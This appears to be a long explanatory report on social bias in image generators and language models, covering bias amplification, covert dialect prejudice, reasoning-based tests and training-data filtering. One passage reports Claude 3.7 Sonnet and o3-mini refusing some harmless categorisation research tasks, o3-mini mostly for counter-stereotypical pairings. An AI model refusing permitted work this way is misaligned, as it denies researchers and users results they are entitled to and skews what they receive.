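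Image generators have comparable settings. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (*How I Met Your Bias*, 2025) found that the settings for this process can raise or lower bias even when the trained model stays the same. They reasoned that following the prompt more strictly makes pictures look more like the average member of a category, while adding fresh noise during the process should produce rare cases more often.

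Preference training can exaggerate stereotypes or reduce them. If raters slightly prefer stories with familiar characters, the model will write more of those stories. Suppose this triples the odds that a nurse is a woman, from 7:3 to 21:3. The share of nurses who are women then rises from 70% to 87.5%, even if the model samples at random from its probabilities. Developers can produce the opposite effect by rewarding variety.

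### The first measurements

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure that later studies of bias amplification build on. The software it studied labelled photographs instead of generating them, and had to identify what was happening in each picture and who was doing it.

In the training photographs of cooking, about 66% of the cooks were women and 33% were men. When the software labelled new photographs from the same collection, it identified 84% of the cooks as women and 16% as men. Women made up about 60% of the people serving food or drink in the training photographs, but 88% of those the software labelled.

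Cooking and serving are among the more extreme examples. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 points, and fewer than half showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training data.

When a picture is unclear, image-labeling software uses the usual link between an activity and a gender as a clue. Zhao and colleagues constrained the software's final labels so that the overall gender ratios stayed close to those in the training data. This cut the average amplification of gender bias by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. They didn't retrain the model, so much of the amplification must have come from how the software chose its final labels.

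### What image generators draw

In the summer of 2025, Contreras gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning gender (*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, 2025). The table shows the percentage of men in the American workforce and in the pictures, both overall and for three of the generators.

| | Jobs seen as male | Neutral jobs | Jobs seen as female |
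|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% |
| All 13 generators | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |

As a group, the generators exaggerated the male majority in jobs seen as male and mostly drew men in neutral jobs. In jobs seen as female, men made up 22.5% of the pictures, slightly more than their real share, so the figures don't support Contreras's description of the generators as exaggerating female stereotypes too.

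Gen-4 drew men in nearly all the jobs seen as male and women in nearly all those seen as female, so its overall average of 47% men is misleading. Nova Canvas, by contrast, drew a workforce less divided by gender than the real one. Contreras suspects that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the pictures. The figures for single generators are rough because each rests on about 25 pictures. Contreras's company also makes the testing tool.

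Open-source image models often draw men by default, which is different from exaggerating stereotypes. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and even in 57.6% of those showing jobs that women have traditionally held. For example, 82% of American social workers are women, but only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were. A model that exaggerated the stereotype would have drawn nearly all of them as women.

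Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were not steadily better. The share of men was about 77% for the two oldest versions, rose to 81% for SDXL, and then fell to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But Gupta and Brown made every picture 512 pixels wide, and the two newer versions work best at 1,024, so the results for those two may partly reflect the smaller size.

Other generators do depict a mostly female job as entirely female. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev and xAI's Grok-2 drew only women as nurses in response to the baseline prompts, as in the invented example. The percentages suggest a sample of only about ten pictures per job.

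The choice of image generator can matter more than the job it is asked to depict. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish statistics to select jobs with a fairly even balance of men and women. Women made up 48.4% of the people Ideogram drew in these jobs and 3.2% of those DALL·E 3 drew. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 both overwhelmingly draw white, light-skinned people by default, but differ greatly in the gender of the people they draw.

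### How much comes from the prompt?

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect these results a lot. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man for 82.1% of prompts that named a job, but for 65.7% of prompts that described the same job without naming it. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work".

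This matters because researchers' prompts differ greatly from the captions in the training data. Captions are usually longer and more specific, and 59.5% of those Seshadri and colleagues examined mentioned gender. The same word can also have different meanings. "President" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a basketball team, while the short prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produces national leaders.

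When the researchers compared the pictures only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts, about two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell from 12.57 points to 0.68. Captions that mention gender make this test easy, since the model only has to follow them, but amplification was only 2.05 points even for captions that left gender out.

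Stable Diffusion therefore mostly reproduces the imbalances in its data when prompts resemble the text it was trained on. This is a strong objection to the claim that image models inherently magnify bias in their data. But it doesn't affect comparisons with the workforce, such as those by Contreras and by Gupta and Brown, because the training data can itself differ greatly from reality.

### Fictional workers in text

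Language models default even more strongly to one typical case. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 jobs. The prompt named only the job and the country, and the model supplied the person's name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary.

In the typical job, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89%. The researchers used the default temperature settings, which allow some randomness, so the models must have given the usual gender a probability close to 100%. The exaggeration was therefore present before the software picked an output. Preference training could explain this, but the audit covered only finished products, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that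 of the original data.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, most of the invented workers were of the gender that is in the minority in that job in real life. In 20 of those 27, the majority were women. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, though the real figure is 20%. Van der Linden and colleagues think that AI developers' efforts to increase diversity have overcorrected.

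The models also distorted race. Averaged over all jobs and models, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low and that of white workers 31 points too low, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented. Gemini varied race more realistically than the others but still made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, so a developer can evidently increase variety overall without removing particular stereotypes.

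### Some disparities grow and others reverse

Counting men and women doesn't show where a disparity comes from. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) split the gap between two groups into three parts and compared each with real survey data. Ten language models with downloadable weights wrote short stories about people, and another model extracted facts such as income and health from the stories.

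Diabetes is the clearest example. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely Black and Hispanic adults are to have it than white adults. The first column comes from an American health survey and the second from stories written by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B.

| Part of the gap | Survey | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: between people who are otherwise similar | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Through education, income, weight and exercise | +2.7 | −6.3 |
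| Through background differences such as age | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Total | +3.2 | −9.7 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic adults have a higher risk of diabetes than similar white adults, but they are also younger on average, which hides part of the difference. Qwen reversed the first two parts of the gap, so diabetes was more common among white people in its stories.

Plečko also replaced, in stages, the real relationships with a model's own. The model first supplied only the outcome, such as diabetes, then also factors such as education and income, and finally everything. Three parts at three stages in three surveys give 27 effects per model. The other two surveys covered monthly marijuana use by race and low pay by sex.

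Most of the real effects put minorities or women at a disadvantage. The models amplified some of these disadvantages (15% to 44%, depending on the model), shrank others (30% to 59%), and reversed the rest (7% to 44%). Google's Gemma 3 27B amplified 44% and reversed 26%, while Qwen 3.5 27B amplified 15% and reversed 44%.

A reversal isn't necessarily an improvement. A health adviser who relied on Qwen's stories would underestimate a real risk to Black and Hispanic patients. Reversals can also create a false stereotype. In the drug survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 points less likely than similar white people to use marijuana every month, but in Gemma's stories they were 4.3 points more likely.

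The percentages of effects that grew or shrank are less reliable than these examples, because Plečko counts any change in size, however small, and some of the changes may be due to chance. The split into three parts also depends on assumptions about what causes what, for example that income affects health rather than the other way round.

### Training on a model's own output

Text and pictures from today's models end up on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next ones. If each model slightly exaggerates the stereotypes in its training data, the exaggeration could grow with each generation.

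In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. The trained model then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training data for the next model, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier labeled each article's political leaning.

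Before this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right, 47.9% were centrist and about 5% leaned left. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The share rose further as models learned from each other's output, and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation.

Wang and colleagues made each model always choose its likeliest continuation so that others could reproduce the results. The same setting turns a 70% share of nurses into 100%, and more random output might have produced less drift. The articles also became repetitive and, by the tenth generation, largely incoherent, so their political labels are less meaningful in later generations.

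Researchers call this loss of quality model collapse, and it seems to be a separate problem from growing bias. Keeping 10% of the human articles in every round prevented the collapse and held the right-leaning share to 41.9% in the tenth generation. But in a second experiment, which started with only centrist articles, the same remedy kept the text readable while the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The retained human articles were all centrist, so they could only reinforce the imbalance.

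The team also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with each problem. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed with political bias and 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the overlap of about 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated (3,243 × 1,033 ÷ 9,216). This fits the view that the two problems have different causes.

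Bias can also shrink when a language model repeatedly generates text from its own earlier output. In another experiment, which ran for three generations, gender bias rose by 36% when the starting text had little of it, but fell by 26% when the starting text had a lot. In both cases, the bias moved towards the model's usual level.

Suppose a model's usual level of bias is 0.3, and each generation moves the text's bias a third of the remaining way to that level. Text that starts at 0.1 then goes to 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24, while text that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Both would eventually settle at 0.3. By contrast, a model that always picked the more common case would turn a majority of 51% into 100% in one generation.

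GPT-2 also levelled off after its sixth generation, but by then it was much more lopsided than when it began. The practical questions are therefore where a model settles and whether its developers add enough balanced human material to shift that point.

### People absorb the bias too

Exaggeration can also spread through the people who use these systems. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 people, who formed first impressions of characters with the help of recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers controlled whether the recommendations used traits that fit or contradicted gender stereotypes.

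People stereotyped the characters somewhat even without recommendations. Stereotypical recommendations made them do so significantly more, even when the system gave no reasons. Recommendations that went against the stereotype removed and even reversed this bias. Their influence didn't spread as well, though it spread better when GPT-3.5 explained its recommendation.

The experiments show how biased advice affects people, but not how often GPT-3.5 gives such advice unprompted, because the researchers chose the stereotypes. Forming a first impression of a character is also very different from deciding whom to hire or promote. Still, people who absorb a stereotype from a chatbot may repeat it when they write online, and that text can become training data.

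### Language models that rank posts

Companies are also starting to use language models to choose what people see, which brings the models' biases into feeds. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes some groups of authors less visible. The study used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, race, politics and other characteristics in a survey. GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repeatedly chose ten posts out of a hundred.

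At first the models received only the text of the posts. They favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated ones, especially about news and social issues. Authors aged 65 or over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. For authors aged 25 to 34, the share was 2.7 points lower among recommended posts, and for Black authors it was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Left-leaning and right-leaning authors also wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, while centrists wrote a smaller share.

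A model that chooses posts on certain topics more often can favor one age group over another, even without any information about the authors. News and social issues accounted for 48.7% of the posts by people aged 65 or over, but only 15.3% of those by people aged 18 to 24. Suppose a model is twice as likely to choose a post on these subjects as any other. An average post by an older author then has a relative chance of (2 × 0.487) + 0.513 = 1.487, compared with (2 × 0.153) + 0.847 = 1.153 for a younger one, so the model is 29% more likely to choose the older author's post.

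Topic, length, tone and the other features the researchers measured explain only part of the gaps. Controlling for these features shrank the typical statistically significant link between an author's group and the model's choices by about a third, and most links remained significant. The models may be responding to other aspects of how people write, such as dialect.

Pagan and colleagues then showed the models likes, retweets and follower counts, which generally widened the existing gaps because these numbers reflect who already gets attention. Also telling the models the post authors' race, gender, age and other characteristics changed little, so hiding such details from a ranking system does little to make it neutral.

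The instructions had a larger effect on the gaps. Older authors' advantage grew to 11.5 points when the researchers asked for controversial posts, but became a disadvantage of 1.7 points when they asked for posts likely to be popular. None of the six instructions eliminated the gaps.

These effects are modest, and a post's topic predicted the models' choices much better than its author's group did. The sample was also older and more centrist than Twitter's users, and the models' rankings were not personalized, unlike those in a real feed. A platform that used such a model might correct some of these gaps or make them worse, because its users' clicks would affect later rankings.

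## How prejudiced are chatbots when tested indirectly?

Chatbots that reject racist statements often still rely on stereotypes when a prompt only hints at a person's background. Language models given the same message in two dialects link the African American English version with less flattering traits and less prestigious jobs. Preference training has made models much more positive about groups that a prompt names, but has done little to reduce this covert prejudice. The effect is usually larger when a model must compare two people than when it assesses one at a time.

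### The same tweet in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and then judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. One of their sources was a set of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

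The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". No prompt mentioned race, so any consistent difference had to come from the text itself. A log ratio expresses the difference:

association = log(probability after African American English ÷ probability after standard English)

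Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the first version and 0.2% after the second. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, 0.69. A word equally likely after both versions scores zero, and a negative score means the word is more likely after the standard English version.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans which words best described various ethnic groups. For the three older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three words were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

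Neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against errors adequately explained the results. The researchers tested these explanations using texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. Tweets with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

### Why preference training misses it

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had not received it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

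| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit mention of African Americans | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Only text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 (no significant change) |

Preference training made the overt associations much more positive and left the covert ones roughly unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models with preference training show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant.

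The researchers' explanation is that developers remove only the prejudice they know to look for. Common preference-training datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects alike, and developers rarely tested for unequal treatment.

Other stages of training may make matters worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that filters for web data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Preference training relies on reward models, which predict which answers raters would prefer. These models were about 4% less accurate on average with text in African American English, and often favoured standard English.

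GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than preference training. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differ only in the training after pre-training. The researchers had both versions assign the words "black" and "white" to negative concepts. Choosing at random would give "black" 50% of the time. The base version chose it 64.1% of the time, and the version with further training chose it 91.4% of the time.

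According to the paper, further training makes the model less likely to treat "black" as a reference to race, so its safeguards don't apply. When the prompts contained racial names, the share fell to 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction. On this explanation, the safeguard activates only when a prompt is recognisably about race. But the result also raises doubt about what the test measures, because if the model reads "black" as a colour, its answers may partly reflect phrases such as "a black mood" rather than beliefs about people.

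### Word associations and decisions

The same doubt applies to part of *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on the paper's initial tests. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time.

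They then gave eight models a word-association test. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", beside each. The score adds two shares and subtracts one:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are stereotypical) + (share of Ben's words that are stereotypical) − 1

A score of 1 means every label fits the stereotype, 0 means there is no pattern, and −1 means a complete reversal. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 labelled five of seven humanities "girl" and five of seven sciences "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives a score of 1.

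Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed a significant bias. The effect was much weaker when the labels were African or Arab names instead of "black" and "white", and it disappeared for Asian and Hispanic names. This suggests that the colour words inflate the racial scores.

Colour words can't explain the results of a second test, though, in which the models wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to two roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. When a married couple called Julia and Ben had to run two workshops, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. Decisions were less biased than word associations overall, but 19 of the 21 stereotypes again had a significant effect. One effect ran against the stereotype, with the models favouring gay candidates.

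GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, such a decision would be 73% likely at a score of 1. But the researchers put both tasks in one prompt, one after the other, so part of the link may come from GPT-4 matching its second answer to its first.

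The German study below also found a case in which associations and decisions pointed in opposite directions.

### Seven German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used both of these tests on ten models: nine with downloadable weights and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations that a native speaker had checked. The models saw the texts in half the tests, and in the other half saw only a label identifying the writer as a user of standard German or of a particular dialect.

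The models linked dialect writers with being uneducated, careless, closed-minded, bad-tempered and rural. In the decision test, 117 of 120 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt showed a significant bias. When given the texts, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice in more than 95% of decisions about education. For example, it chose the dialect writer to apply for farm work and the other writer to apply for a job as a psychiatrist.

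Some of these associations have a basis in fact. Dialect speakers live in rural areas more often than other Germans, so a model that guesses "rural" will often be right. The association with "careless" is harder to defend this way, and even an association that is accurate on average is a poor reason to turn down an individual.

Germans also tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. The models' decisions matched this view, but most of the significant results in the word-association test linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness. Anyone relying on the association test alone would therefore have predicted the models' decisions incorrectly.

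Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing it. The label produced more bias in 88% of the decision tests where the two differed significantly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found less bias with explicit prompts, because their prompts named African Americans rather than a dialect. Developers have trained models to be careful about race, but Bui and colleagues suggest that they have largely overlooked dialect. If so, a label makes the stereotype easier to apply.

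Like Hofmann and colleagues, the team checked whether the models were reacting to unfamiliar spelling. They gave each word of the standard German texts a 50% chance of an error, such as a swapped letter or a missing word. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against dialect than against the texts with errors, though not every difference was significant.

### Comparing two people side by side

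Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of American tweets. Three models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first with the two versions in separate prompts and then with both in the same prompt.

When the models rated each version of a tweet separately, they favoured standard English on almost every trait, though often only slightly. The gap in how articulate a tweet seemed was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, depending on the model. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap rose by 52%, and 11 of the 12 traits showed a large effect.

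These SDs measure how much the gap varies from one pair of tweets to the next, so a small but consistent gap counts as a large effect. If a model rated the standard version 0.2 points higher on average, and the gap typically varied by 0.2 points, the effect would be 1 SD. The figures therefore reflect how reliably a model favours one dialect more than how far apart its ratings are.

Even a small difference in ratings matters if it is consistent and an employer uses the ratings to rank people. Suppose a model consistently rates one applicant's message 4.1 for intelligence and another applicant's message, which says the same thing in a different dialect, 3.9. Both get an interview if the employer interviews everyone above 3.5, but the second applicant never does if the employer interviews only the top-rated applicant.

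Labelling the tweets by dialect widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model from OpenAI, but only in side-by-side comparisons. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rated tweets separately, labels made them slightly less biased. The effect of comparison isn't universal, because other versions of Llama showed weaker covert bias than Llama 3.1 8B when given both tweets together.

Bai and colleagues had found a similar difference with GPT-4. When they asked about one person at a time, it agreed almost as readily that female students should study science as humanities. Some bias remained in these yes-or-no answers, mostly because GPT-4 approved undesirable roles more often for members of marginalised groups than for members of advantaged ones. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute to the bias in comparisons, because raters teach the model by choosing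 between two answers.

### Counting the steps before an answer

All these tests examine a model's answers. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) instead examines the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Researchers can count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in those steps.

Its design follows the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures by pressing one of two keys. In the race version, most people respond faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. Psychologists traditionally treat this difference in speed as a sign of implicit bias. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes the number of reasoning tokens as a similar measure of effort.

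In one example, researchers instructed a model always to categorise men with career and women with family, then asked about "Steve". The model used 64 reasoning tokens, compared with 192 when the instruction paired men with family instead. The researchers repeated this test with 10 sets of categories and 20 wordings of the question.

| Categories | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
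|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | More tokens for the unusual pairing | More |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | More | More |
| Young and old people, pleasant or unpleasant | More | More |
| White and Black Americans, pleasant or unpleasant (two of three word lists) | More | Fewer |
| Men and women, with career, mathematics or science | More | Fewer |

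OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for pairings that went against the usual association than for pairings that matched it. Its effects were medium to large in nine of the ten sets, while DeepSeek-R1's were smaller.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern for race and gender, using fewer tokens for counter-stereotypical pairings. It often recognised the Implicit Association Test, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning. It mentioned the test more often with counter-stereotypical pairings. Lee and Lai suggest that Claude's safety training caused the reversal, but their data don't clearly support this.

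Claude and o3-mini also differed in which tasks they refused. Claude refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of those refusals involved stereotypical pairings. o3-mini refused only 6%, but 85% of its refusals involved counter-stereotypical pairings, so it refused to link Black names with pleasant words more often than with unpleasant ones. This pattern is arguably more troubling than a difference in token counts, because a refusal changes what the user receives.

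### Prejudice or unfamiliarity?

A model may reason for longer simply because an instruction is unusual. All five models used more tokens when told to pair insects with pleasant words, which few people would call prejudice. Web text rarely describes insects as pleasant, so the instruction conflicts with what the models learned. Instructions to pair women with careers may take more tokens for the same reason.

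Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human test. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions of the Implicit Association Test on 39 topics. The analysis suggests that scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. If so, a similar result from a language model is weaker evidence of prejudice than it first appears. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, objects more generally to assuming that a model's intermediate text reveals how it thinks.

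But unfamiliarity and prejudice partly overlap as explanations. A pairing can be unfamiliar because the training text is full of stereotypes, and some psychologists think people pick up implicit bias in much the same way. The association matters to the people concerned if it affects decisions, which Lee and Lai's experiment can't show because the instructions fixed the right answer in advance.

A stronger test would compare pairings that are equally rare in the training text, only some of which contradict a social stereotype. If models still used more tokens on the pairings that contradict a stereotype, unfamiliarity alone could not explain the gap. Researchers would also need to check whether models with larger gaps make more biased decisions.

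### Does reasoning help?

A chatbot's answers can change when it reasons first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeats Bai and colleagues' word-association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
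| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 (not significant) |

With reasoning, bias fell by more than two-thirds in the GPT and Claude families and barely changed in the others. The GPT comparison involves two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop there. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so the researchers asked it to think step by step.

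Reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt most, followed by the link between gender and career. Both are well-known stereotypes. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses. It also did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative overtones of "cause", which often appears beside words like "damage".

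Reasoning may give a model the chance to recognise a sensitive topic and apply what it learned in training. That would fit the results from *Aligned but Blind*, where bias fell once the prompt made race explicit. If so, reasoning would do less to reduce prejudices that developers have not trained against, which may include those about dialect. The 15 stereotypes did not include dialect, so this remains a guess.

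### What the tests suggest about hiring

Hofmann and colleagues had models match 84 occupations to the writers of tweets. The models linked speakers of African American English least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with those such as cook, soldier, guard and singer. Jobs that the models associated more strongly with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, though this association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

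They also staged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. Real trials involve other evidence, so these gaps show only that dialect can influence a model's judgement when it has nothing else to go on.

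A job application usually contains much more information, such as qualifications and experience, which could outweigh a small preference for one dialect. But the preference could also decide between two otherwise equal candidates. The decision tests by Bai and colleagues and by Bui and colleagues also force an unusual choice, since one person must take the better job and the other the worse. Software that produces a shortlist is closer to these comparisons, while software that checks each application against fixed requirements is closer to the one-person tests, in which GPT-4 was less biased.

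The direction of the bias varies too. Models favoured gay candidates in the decision test, and in the audit of fictional workers by van der Linden and colleagues, Gemini made most of the software developers women. Employers therefore can't assume a model will favour the same groups that human recruiters have favoured. They can test for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or dialect, using their own prompts, and comparing both the scores and the final rankings.

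### Older models, and larger ones

The models in these experiments are older than those companies were selling in December 2026. The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested, GPT-4, came out in 2023, and Bai and colleagues finished their main tests in May 2024. Kondapally and colleagues published in 2026 but used models from 2024. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, among the most recent models in any of the studies, both date from August 2025.

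Improving models' general ability doesn't seem to remove covert bias by itself. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. In the German study, when models from the same family made decisions based on dialect texts, the larger model was more biased in all 22 significant comparisons. GPT-5 Mini, the newest of the ten models, linked dialect texts with a lack of education every time.

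## How do developers reduce prejudice and toxicity in a model?

Developers can get a chatbot to refuse almost all openly harmful requests but few harmless ones, mainly through training and standing instructions. Unequal treatment of people is harder to remove. In realistic hiring tests in 2025, instructions not to discriminate failed, but editing the models' internal calculations removed most of the bias. Filtering the training data, the first step, has sometimes deleted text by and about the minorities developers wanted to protect.

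### Filtering and rebalancing the data

The simplest data filter is a list of banned words. A more advanced one is a toxicity classifier that scores each document so the developer can drop those above a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both use classifiers to clean their training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. In these descriptions, neither company says how much the filtering helps, so the best evidence comes from older and smaller models.

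Filtering training data with word lists has a poor record. To build C4, a widely used collection of web text, Google researchers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed 42% of the documents that software identified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it identified as the English typical of white Americans.

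Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 of the deleted pages containing each word, and 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. A word list can't distinguish pornography from a page of health advice that uses some of the same words.

Classifiers make subtler mistakes with similar results. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several early detoxification methods on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One method trained the model further on text that a classifier had rated harmless, and others steered it away from toxic words as it wrote. All of them made GPT-2 worse at predicting African American English and text that mentions minorities, more so than white-aligned English. The classifiers had learned to associate the dialect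 with toxicity, so a model that avoided toxic text also avoided the dialect. A chatbot built this way would probably work less well for people who speak it.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found the same drawback in a larger model when they filtered its original training data (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They also found that human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the text it still flagged as toxic. Past a certain point, stricter filtering mostly removed text that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

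In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models write less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. The second effect matters because developers now use language models to judge other models' answers.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity while they generated text. After this correction, models whose training data included about 10% 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, and the correction did less damage to their general ability.

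The researchers think that a model trained on many examples of abuse represents it as a more distinct concept, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. Their models had only about a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the best proportion of abusive examples for a commercial model could be very different. The method also depends on the later correction, because without it the model would be more toxic than one trained on fewer such examples.

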